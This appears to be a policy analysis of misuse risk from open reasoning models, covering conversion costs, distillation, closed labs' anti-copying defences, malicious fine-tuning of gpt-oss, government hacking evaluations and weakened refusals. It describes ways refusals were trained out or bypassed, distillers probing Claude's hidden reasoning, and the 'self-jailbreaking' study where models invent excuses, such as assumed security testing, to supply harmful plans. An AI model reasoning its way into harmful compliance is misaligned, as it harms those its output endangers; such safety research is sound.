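Ord pointed out that this is a limit on the information available, and that some information is worth more. Knowing whether a program works matters more than knowing the exact wording of a forum comment. Developers can also get more information from each attempt by grading it in more detail. Xiaomi did this with an AI grader that compared the successful attempts at a task and gave more credit to the better ones. The grader used 12.7% of Xiaomi's reinforcement learning budget for Pro.

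Ord suspected that reinforcement learning would make models very good at the tasks they are trained on without improving them much elsewhere. If so, a cheap conversion that uses only mathematics problems would add little to a model's ability in biology or hacking. The evidence from SU-01, whose reinforcement learning covered only mathematics and physics, is mixed. It scored 69.4% on olympiad-style chemistry questions, up from 57.5% for the model it started from, but 25.0% in biology, down from 27.5%. Some of the chemistry gain may come from the supervised training, which included general science.

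In a separate estimate, Ord compared reinforcement learning with inference, which means running a trained model. OpenAI had published two charts for o1 showing its AIME score against computing. In one, using 100 times as much computing to answer the questions raised the score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second line is roughly half as steep, so matching the 60-point gain would take two factors of 100, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. (Without rounding the slope to a half, the answer is about 4,300.)

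Epoch AI replied that this is a lot to conclude from two charts with few points and no numbers on the computing axis. The slope also depends on the training method. In one study at a much smaller scale, a better method more than doubled GRPO's slope. If the same were true of o1, a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning would help about as much as a 100-fold increase in inference. Epoch AI also noted that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference, but agreed that inference often seems more efficient for tasks a model can already do.

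On both lines, each further gain requires multiplying the amount of computing, and that matters more here than Ord's exact number. A moderately good conversion therefore takes much less computing than one that matches the best. Someone with a mediocre conversion can make up part of the difference by running it for longer.

### The cost of running the model

SU-01 scored 21 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad when it answered each problem once, enough for a bronze medal. Li and colleagues then had it check and rewrite its own proofs, accepting a proof only after it had passed five checks in a row. This extra computation raised the score to 35, the minimum for gold.

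On a similar American competition, the first draft of a proof typically took 106,000 tokens and each check took 28,700. Even a proof that needed no corrections took about 250,000 tokens, including checks. Li and colleagues allowed up to ten separate tries per problem, each with up to 30 rounds of checking and rewriting. Agents can use even more. Ord mentions software and research tasks on which testers let o3 use about 16 million tokens per task.

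A trillion-parameter model stored at about four bits per parameter takes roughly 510 gigabytes and fits on one eight-chip server. Renting that server costs $16 an hour at the price used here, or about $140,000 a year. A business and some criminals can afford that, but one server can run only a limited number of agents at a time.

These costs fall quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 next year and $500 the year after. Part of the saving comes from small models that imitate larger ones. Epoch AI warns that such models tend to be brittle and to do better on tests than in practice.

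An official reasoning model and an equally good home-made one cost the same to run, so running costs limit the use of both equally. The official one is cheaper only when the home-made one is worse and needs more attempts to get the same result.

### Who can convert a base model

There is much more evidence about what conversions cost than about who has tried them for harmful purposes, so what follows is mostly inferred from the costs.

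**An individual** with some machine-learning skill and a few thousand dollars can convert a base model of up to about 30 billion parameters into a reasoning model. Training on existing reasoning traces takes an afternoon. Reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model takes a day or two and costs about $600. Allowing for mistakes, the whole conversion probably takes a few weeks. The converted model can be very good at competition mathematics but will be a much weaker agent than the leading open models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks, Xiaomi's 9-billion-parameter model scored 52.8 after reinforcement learning, compared with 89.9 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. An individual can't realistically repeat the conversion of V3 into R1, which needed 512 chips for almost twelve days.

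**A criminal group** may have enough money for a conversion like R1's. The published cost is less than $300,000, which a successful gang could pay several times over. Finding people who can run the training would be harder, and a cluster of hundreds of chips is presumably difficult to rent without attracting attention. For most groups, a setup like SU-01's, with fewer than 100 chips and a model of about 30 billion parameters, seems a more realistic upper limit. Even that might take several months and produce a model strong in only a few areas. A group would usually do better to download a finished reasoning model and spend the money on running it. An official release probably makes the most difference to these groups, because they have uses for a strong model and would struggle to produce one.

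**A company** with an experienced training team can convert the largest open base models. The final runs are short, at about twelve days for R1 and about nine for all of Olmo 3's original post-training. Preparation and later improvements take longer. Ai2 trained its model for another three weeks to produce the better Olmo 3.1, and Moonshot AI took about four months to follow Kimi K2 with a reasoning version, even though it knew the model well. An outside company would therefore probably need a few months and several million dollars, including experiments. It could get close to the official version in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Matching the official version's performance as an agent would be harder, because the company would have to build or buy thousands of realistic tasks. Few such companies would misuse the result, but one might publish it.

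A state with good engineers and access to chips can do anything a company can, at a cost that is trivial next to a defence budget. It can also add training material that commercial developers leave out. For example, an intelligence agency could build practice tasks from its own hacking tools and produce a model more dangerous at hacking than the official version. The delay is again likely to be months, or longer if the state has to recruit a team first. Conversion is clearly cheap for a capable state, and the official reasoning version mostly saves it time.

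## How an open reasoning model helps to convert other base models

The B→R rule compares a reasoning model only with its own base. But anyone who downloads R1 can have it work through thousands of problems, then train another company's base model on the results. R1 can therefore add risk through models that DeepSeek did not make, and a comparison with V3 does not include that risk.

A misuser might convert another base model instead of running R1 mainly because R1 is so large. Its 671 billion parameters fill about 671 gigabytes at one byte each and need a server. A model with 32 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at four bits each and fits on a good gaming PC. Some people might also prefer another base model because it covers their subject or language better.

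### R1's distilled models

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek demonstrated the method itself by training six Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples from R1's pipeline. It went through the data two or three times and used no reinforcement learning. Five of the six were base models, so this is better evidence about base models than s1, which started from an instruction-tuned model.

The smallest of the six models, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model without reasoning training, scored 9.3%. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6%, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model 70.0%, and R1 79.8%. DeepSeek published all six models but not the 800,000 examples.

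DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on the same 32-billion-parameter base. The run lasted more than 10,000 steps, and the model generated 512 answers per step, or over five million in total.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
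| R1's examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The reinforcement learning run does not look botched, since the resulting model roughly matched QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own early reasoning model, which scored 50.0% on the AIME. The comparison leaves out the cost of making R1, which is right from an outsider's point of view because outsiders get R1 for free.

### Why copying works better for small models

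GRPO can only reinforce what a model already writes, and a small model rarely writes a long, correct solution to a hard problem. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters failed for a related reason. The models' answers grew longer but tended to be repetitive, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. Reinforcement learning can work at that size, since a later run on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 22.3% on AIME, but DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 55.5%.

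R1's traces contain solutions that a much larger model found by trial and error. The small model can learn from every token of these solutions without having to find them itself.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) has a cleaner comparison of reinforcement learning and distillation, because both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already trained on a teacher's outputs. Reinforcement learning raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% and took 17,920 chip-hours. On-policy distillation, in which a stronger model corrects the student's own text, raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, distillation would cost $3,600 and reinforcement learning about $36,000. Distillation also raised the share of problems the model solved within 64 tries from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged, but that difference is only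 one problem on a 30-problem test.

On-policy distillation in practice requires the teacher's weights, so someone converting a base model gets more from an open reasoning model than from a file of its traces. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) describes a variant that also uses the version of the teacher from before reinforcement learning. Publishing a base model along with the reasoning model may therefore help others convert their own base models more than publishing the reasoning model alone.

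Training on a reasoning model's traces mainly helps weaker models catch up. None of the six models distilled from R1 matched it on the AIME, and DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

### Public collections of traces

The obvious reply to all this is that a converter can get traces without a new release. In December 2026 that is clearly true.

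*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) describes a series of public datasets that began soon after R1 appeared. Each row of the table shows a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on one of these datasets.

| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0 |

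In the same tests, DeepSeek's own distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.3%, so outsiders using public data overtook it within months. They ran more than 1,000 experiments to find the final recipe. Collecting up to 16 answers to each question helped. Filtering out bad answers made no significant difference, which is consistent with s1's success using reasoning traces that were often wrong.

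"OpenThoughts: Data Recipes for Reasoning Models" also found that reasoning traces from QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, trained better models than traces from R1, even though R1 scored higher on the benchmarks. A model's benchmark scores are therefore an unreliable guide to how useful its traces are for training other models.

Newer collections are easy to find. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) uses 545,844 English chat records with reasoning from Nvidia's Nemotron Post-Training Dataset v2. *SoFT* (2026) cites public sets of about a million traces each from Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and another from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

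Most of these traces exist because somebody published an open reasoning model. The collections are a good reason to think that the next release will add little risk, but they are not evidence against the view that R1 added a lot.

### What closed developers did to protect their traces

Reasoning traces can also come from closed models, and the s1 team used one, but many closed developers now show users only a brief summary. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, proposed a compromise that removes the model's remarks to itself and reorders its intermediate conclusions. The result keeps the information readers want, but student models of several sizes learned less from it. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, found that others can still use a closed model to improve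 their own models' reasoning when the full traces are hidden, so summaries give only partial protection.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Some of the requests were for Claude to write out reasoning step by step. OpenAI told Congress the same month that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to evade its defences, according to a memo described in the Taipei Times (2026).

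Anthropic responded by using software to detect such requests, checking some types of account more strictly, and sharing information with other companies, but the copying continued. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported Anthropic's claim that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million. It attributed another 23 million to Moonshot AI, up from 3.4 million in the February report. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but the first measures evidently did not stop these companies.

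Anthropic has since added more defences. Claude now summarises its reasoning, new accounts can no longer change the text that precedes it, and suspicious customers may have to prove their identity. The evidence on whether these defences work is mixed. One lab tested over 12,000 ways of getting at Claude's reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Z.ai had more trouble copying the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. It gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

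These are one company's accusations against its competitors. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called them an attempt to curb China's progress and noted that distillation is common in the industry (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and often legitimate, but objects to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms.

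IDC's *In Defense of Open Models* (2026) argues that because closed developers control access to their models, they should protect themselves with identity checks, usage limits and account suspensions, without asking governments to restrict open models. Anthropic already uses some of these measures. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

So a large company can get training data from closed models even when their developers try to prevent it. A small group would struggle to run thousands of fake accounts, although it could probably collect a few thousand answers. It can also benefit indirectly from the data a large company collects. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and Alibaba has published weights for some Qwen 3.5 models. Anyone can collect traces from those models without using Anthropic's.

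### How much one more open model adds

Once several comparable open reasoning models can serve as teachers, another one helps people convert a base model only if it teaches better than the others or adds something useful when combined with them. A rough calculation shows how quickly the benefit of adding a teacher shrinks.

Suppose that converters try every available teacher and keep the best student, and that the AIME scores of students whose teachers are at the same level follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The 5 is a guess, but a fairly generous one, because the step from OpenThinker2 to OpenThinker3 added only 8.3 points while combining a different teacher with a better recipe. Under these assumptions, each new teacher adds one draw from the curve, and the expected gain is the resulting increase in the expected maximum.

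| New open teacher at the same level | Expected gain for the best student (points) |
| --- | --- |
| First | 25.6 |
| Second | 2.8 |
| Third | 1.4 |
| Sixth | 0.5 |

The figure for the first teacher comes from an experiment and is the difference between training Qwen2.5-32B on R1's examples and training it with reinforcement learning. The other figures come from the assumed curve. Doubling the standard deviation would double them, but the sixth teacher would still add only about one point. The later gains may be even smaller in practice, because many open models learned from similar data and probably have similar strengths.

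The first figure somewhat overstates what R1 added, because another open reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, was already available and could supply traces. But R1 scored almost 30 points higher on the AIME, which made it the first open teacher at that level. A stronger teacher raises the level that any student model could reach. Before such a teacher is released, equally good traces are available only from closed models, whose developers try to hide them. Hiding them does little to stop anyone from copying reasoning at that level once an open model can supply the traces.

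Being first to release an open model of a given quality helps converters only until the next comparable one arrives. By Raschka's measure, the strongest American open-weight model was 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026, and other Chinese models may have been closer. If Moonshot AI had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro closed and that gap had stayed the same, converters would have waited about 12 weeks at most for an equally good open teacher. Over two years, the release gives them about 13% more time with a teacher of that quality. Releasing a sixth comparable model would give them essentially no extra time. The early weeks may matter more than later ones because defenders have had the least time to prepare.

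Whether a model is "first" also depends on the subject. The OpenThoughts collections cover mathematics, programming and science, where many other teachers are now available. A model with unremarkable overall scores could still be the first good open teacher for a less common skill, such as finding security flaws over many hours of work. Its developer can strengthen the effect by also publishing practice tasks, as Xiaomi did with MiMo-V2.6. Even traces on harmless subjects may matter if the teacher is strong enough. Anthropic found that copying a leading model can help another model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about either.

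## What reasoning training does to dangerous capabilities and to refusals

Researchers mostly measure the effects of reasoning training with math and programming problems, which are only loosely related to harm. A model with a better AIME score is more dangerous only if weak reasoning was preventing someone from misusing it. Some harmful projects fail because nobody involved knows enough, and others because they take dozens of steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the attempt. Reasoning training should help far more with long chains of steps than with missing knowledge.

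### Missing knowledge and long chains of steps

Growing a dangerous virus depends heavily on knowledge, including facts about that virus and practical laboratory skill, much of which experienced scientists never write down. A cyberattack depends more on solving a long series of problems. The attacker looks for a way into a network, finds out what is there, and uses each machine to reach the next.

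Longer thinking does little to improve accuracy on purely factual questions. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave such questions to 14 reasoning models without web access and made each model think for longer, but accuracy hardly changed for most of them. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote over eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy. On questions that combine several facts, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3–5 points between low and medium effort, but nothing more at high effort.

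With more time to think, the models often gave more wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues had told most of them to decline questions they couldn't answer, but several did so less often when they thought for longer. On a set of short factual questions, gpt-oss-20b's error rate rose by about 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one trace, the model guesses that a researcher received an honour "maybe in 2005" and then concludes that the date is fairly certain, without having found any evidence.

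Information theory explains why. Suppose nobody could work out a fact from the question, as with a stranger's birthday. Let A be the right answer, M the trained model and Y whatever the model writes. Anything that Y reveals about A must come from M, so in simplified form

I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; M)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. More thinking changes Y but leaves the right-hand side where it was.

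This study varied how long already trained reasoning models think, and did not compare models before and after reasoning training. Zhao and colleagues also note that some thinking can still be better than none. But similar logic applies to much of the training. Rewards for correct mathematics answers contain no facts about viruses, so a model can't learn any from them. However, a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning traces can learn facts from them that it lacked.

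Hacking also suits reinforcement learning better because success is easy to check. Xiaomi could automatically reward MiMo-V2.6 for triggering bugs because a program either crashes or doesn't, whereas checking whether someone has grown a virus correctly takes laboratory work. Someone misusing a model for hacking can likewise see when an attempt fails and try again, while a novice following confident but wrong laboratory instructions may lose weeks before noticing.

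The division between the two fields is only approximate. Working out why an experiment failed takes reasoning, and some hacking requires knowledge of obscure systems. Web access blurs the division further, since a model that searches well can look up what it doesn't know.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to try to make it as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is weak evidence of what an attacker could do by training it further.

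Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with skilled staff, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. They took that attacker's role, using OpenAI's best internal methods on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b. They covered biology and cybersecurity but left out AI self-improvement, the other danger that OpenAI tracks, because the model was not close to a dangerous level and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

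They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it did about as well as before on hard science questions. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and specialised questions, and another for hacking.

The comparison models were three open models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

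| Biology test | Trained gpt-oss against o3 | Trained gpt-oss against open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tacit knowledge (practical know-how) | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in laboratory protocols) | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers on creating biological threats) | Worse | Within noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench (why an experiment went wrong) | Worse | Clearly better |

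SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the trained model did about as well as o3 and 3–5 points better than R1-0528 with a browser.

The other open models fell furthest behind gpt-oss on TroubleshootingBench, which comes closest to testing reasoning about laboratory work. Scientists with PhDs wrote its questions from 52 protocols that they had used and that nobody could find online. The ordinary gpt-oss also beat the other open models on this test, so the lead did not depend on malicious training.

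Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser. On Gryphon Free Response, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained model scored higher than the experts. Wallace and colleagues found that taking the most common answer from many copies of the model gave no better result. That fits the idea that lack of knowledge limits performance in biology, since copies of a model that has learned something false will mostly give the same wrong answer.

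The researchers trained the model to hack using 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on harder, professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. They also tested models on five simulated networks, four easy and one medium, and every model scored zero without hints.

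The hacking version gained so little partly because the sources of improvement in biology were missing. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It didn't try to use the browser in 74% of cases, and browsing helped in only 4%. Other methods, including training on successful attempts by a stronger model, added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

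Most of the model's failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools, ignoring hints and giving up on promising approaches, not from a lack of hacking knowledge. Developers have strong commercial reasons to fix all of these problems because they also interfere with ordinary office and programming work. An open model could therefore become much better at hacking through training that contains no hacking.

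Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability that open models already offered, without advancing the frontier much. If anything, their comparison overstated the difference, because they did not give the rival open models the same malicious training. But they may have underestimated the worst case, because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and their hacking data had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

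However, the test cannot show what reasoning training added, because it began with a model that OpenAI had already trained extensively to reason, and OpenAI has not published the base model. The result compares gpt-oss with rival models, so it does not measure B→R, the difference between a reasoning model and its own base.

To test B→R, a developer could give the same malicious training to its base model, a cheap conversion of that base, and its finished reasoning model. Suppose the three models then scored 20, 50 and 55 on a dangerous task (the numbers are invented). Publishing the finished model would add only five points for anyone able to make the cheap conversion, so the base release would deserve most of the scrutiny. If the scores were 20, 25 and 55 instead, most of the danger would come from publishing the finished model. OpenAI presumably had everything it needed to run this test,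 but it published no such comparison, and the government evaluations of 2026 don't include one either.

### Government tests in 2026

Within a year of OpenAI's test, an open model could attack a simulated network from start to finish. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test open models for hacking ability. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack route that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The test is easier than attacking a real network because nobody defends the simulated one and setting off an alarm has no consequences.

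In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model a month earlier, and 28.5 for the best American closed models. K3 completed every step in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. In ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code and tries to turn it into the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is running code of the model's choice on the target. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on 20 on average.

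Open models usually reach a given level of hacking ability several months after closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the delay at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it matched the older Opus 4.5. AISI thought it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

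The open models were also much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For the price of one Claude attempt, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro. The extra attempts would help only if failures are partly due to chance, rather than the model always getting stuck at the same step.

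In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results on new simulated networks with stronger security. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on three of them, making it the first open model to reach what AISI treats as the level of the best closed models in June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

A high mathematics score is a poor guide to a model's dangerous capabilities or its refusals. The table compares GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, using results from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

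| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science) | 74.5 | 83.0 |
| CTF Archive (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (writing exploits) | 21.4 | 57.2 |

(CAISI ran its own version of ExploitBench here, which may be why GLM-5.2's score differs slightly from the one in the K3 assessment.)

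The mathematics scores are too close to 100 to distinguish the models. FrontierScience scores are further from the maximum, but the gap there is still only 8.5 points, compared with 26 and 36 points on the hacking tests. So a model can reason nearly as well as the best closed models about self-contained problems and still be far worse at attacking software. A cheap conversion that uses only mathematics problems is therefore unlikely to produce a model that is good at hacking.

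Anthropic's researchers were more alarmed by GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it could build complete exploits without human help, an ability they had first seen in Mythos Preview five months earlier. They work for a competitor of Z.ai, but they also cite an assessment in which CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open model for hacking. They add that defenders can use the same abilities to secure their own systems.

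There is much less government evidence on biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions but graded only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. A detailed wrong answer would count as full compliance, so the results can't show whether the model would help someone in a laboratory.

### Comparisons between models that share a base

The progress from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro could come from better pretraining, better reasoning training or both. Comparing two models built on the same base better isolates the effect of reasoning training. But few such pairs have published results on dangerous tasks, and in each, even the weaker model was already a reasoning model.

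DeepSeek's R1 and its update R1-0528 probably have the same base model. CAISI tested both but does not state whether they do.

| Test | R1 | R1-0528 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 16.7 | 35.5 |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting flaws in web applications) | 26.7 | 36.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 25.4 | 44.6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.3 | 73.3 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 72.6 | 81.3 |
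| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 87.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (broad knowledge in many languages) | 82.7 | 81.9 |

The score on hacking challenges doubled, while the two knowledge scores barely moved. We would expect this if reasoning training mainly helps with long chains of steps. But part of the contrast arises because a model that already scores 87.5 has little room to improve. R1-0528 made 12% fewer errors than R1 on MMLU-Pro and failed 13% fewer tasks on CVE-Bench, which is nearly the same improvement. On Cybench it failed 23% fewer. The MMMLU result is better evidence, because R1 was 17 points short of a perfect score there and R1-0528 still did slightly worse.

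Z.ai's GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 also share a base. In a 2026 test of vulnerability research published on Vincenzo Iozzo's website, GLM-5.1 far outperformed GLM-5. Its lead is much smaller, at less than three points, on three general tests of tool use listed in Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.1*. If both results hold, further training on the same base improved the model's ability to do vulnerability research much more than the general tests would suggest, and a developer who looked only at those tests would have missed how large the improvement was.

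Hacking and programming skill may improve together because finding a flaw in a program requires understanding the program. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai's own tests of GLM-5.3 showed the largest improvements in those two areas. The model's score on a general index of economically useful work rose only seven points.

The most important comparison is between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the newer model as K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task. The score on the company's own test of long programming projects rose from 55.95% to 61.2%, which looks like an unremarkable gain.

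The change seems larger in hacking. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found K3 significantly below the best closed models then available. By December, K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June. The two assessments used different networks, so they can't give a single figure for the gain. Still, K3.1 Pro has the same pretraining as K3, and post-training seems to have brought it most of the way to a level that K3 clearly missed in July.

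This is close to what Nesov feared in 2024. K3 became available for anyone to download in late July, when the official assessment placed it well behind the frontier. Three months later, its developer had turned it into a far more capable attacker. The assessment was accurate about K3 as released, but it underestimated what could be made from its weights.

Outsiders may not have been able to do the same, since a run like Moonshot AI's takes training tasks in hundreds of areas and probably costs millions of dollars. The release of K3.1 Pro in November therefore probably gave most misusers a good deal more hacking ability than they could have got from K3.

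All of these pairs measure the effect of more reasoning training on a model that already reasons. The effect on a raw base model could be larger or smaller.

### How reasoning training weakens refusals

A model can become more dangerous by refusing less, even if it learns nothing new. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) gave 313 plainly harmful requests to nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time before reasoning training on harmless subjects such as mathematics, science and code, and 60–95% of the time afterwards.

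The effect appeared in Qwen, Llama and Phi models. It followed both training on reasoning traces and reinforcement learning alone. s1.1, a later version of the s1 model, showed it after training on only a thousand examples. Yong and Bach also cite four earlier studies, including OpenThoughts, in which reasoning models were less safe than the models they came from unless the developer included safety training.

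The models could still recognise harmful requests. When Yong and Bach had three of them classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, the models were right 95–99% of the time. But in their reasoning, the models often made up justifications for answering, which Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking. Asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model wrote that this is a serious crime, suggested that the user may be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and then supplied a plan. The request did not mention security testing. Other models wrote that a question must be for a story or for education. Across the nine models, self-jailbreaking accounted for roughly 20–60% of the harmful answers.

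Yong and Bach looked inside one model to find out why. A model's internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers, and researchers can find a direction in the space of these states that corresponds to a trait such as the tendency to comply. Projecting the state onto that direction gives a score for the trait. On harmful requests, the compliance score was strongly negative for the instruction-tuned Qwen model and strongly positive for s1.1. The invented excuses also lowered a separate score for the request's perceived harmfulness. When Yong and Bach raised that score just after an excuse, the model went back to refusing.

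A small amount of safety data can prevent this damage. Adding as few as 50 examples of careful reasoning about harmful requests to s1.1's training data produced a model that refused more than 95% of harmful requests and reasoned about as well as before. Many reasoning models therefore refuse weakly more because their training left out such examples than because reasoning necessarily conflicts with safety.

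The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Yong and Bach set a low threshold on a five-point scale for counting an answer as harmful, so some of these answers may have been only mildly objectionable. They also limited the models to 500 tokens of thinking, far less than these models normally use. Some of the models may not have refused harmful requests even before reasoning training. DeepSeek made five of its six distilled models from raw base models, so a distilled Llama that complies with everything may differ from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama mainly because DeepSeek started from a different version. The s1.1 models allow a clearer comparison because they started from a Qwen model that did refuse.

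### What refusals are worth in an open model

Weakened refusals matter less than they appear to from these numbers when a reasoning model is compared with its base model, because a raw base model has no trained refusals to remove. If someone starts from an instruction-tuned model instead, ordinary reasoning training may remove most of the refusals by accident, so they often wouldn't need the deliberate training that Zvi assumed would be necessary.

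An official reasoning model may be better at refusing harmful requests, but this does little to stop a determined user. OpenAI trained the refusals out of gpt-oss without much loss of ability, and Wallace and colleagues point out that people have already posted "uncensored" copies of many open models.

Models also fail to refuse some of the most dangerous work. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get around its safeguards. But it refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that stated no malicious purpose. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests either. A model can hardly judge the purpose from the request alone, because a security researcher and a criminal may ask for the same exploit.

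GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models did. CAISI treats such figures as a lower bound on what a misuser could get, because they measure only what people can get by prompting.

Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against Claude. Part of that gap may come from the extra filters Anthropic can run on its own servers. Raising GLM-5.3's refusal rate would do little to stop a serious attacker.

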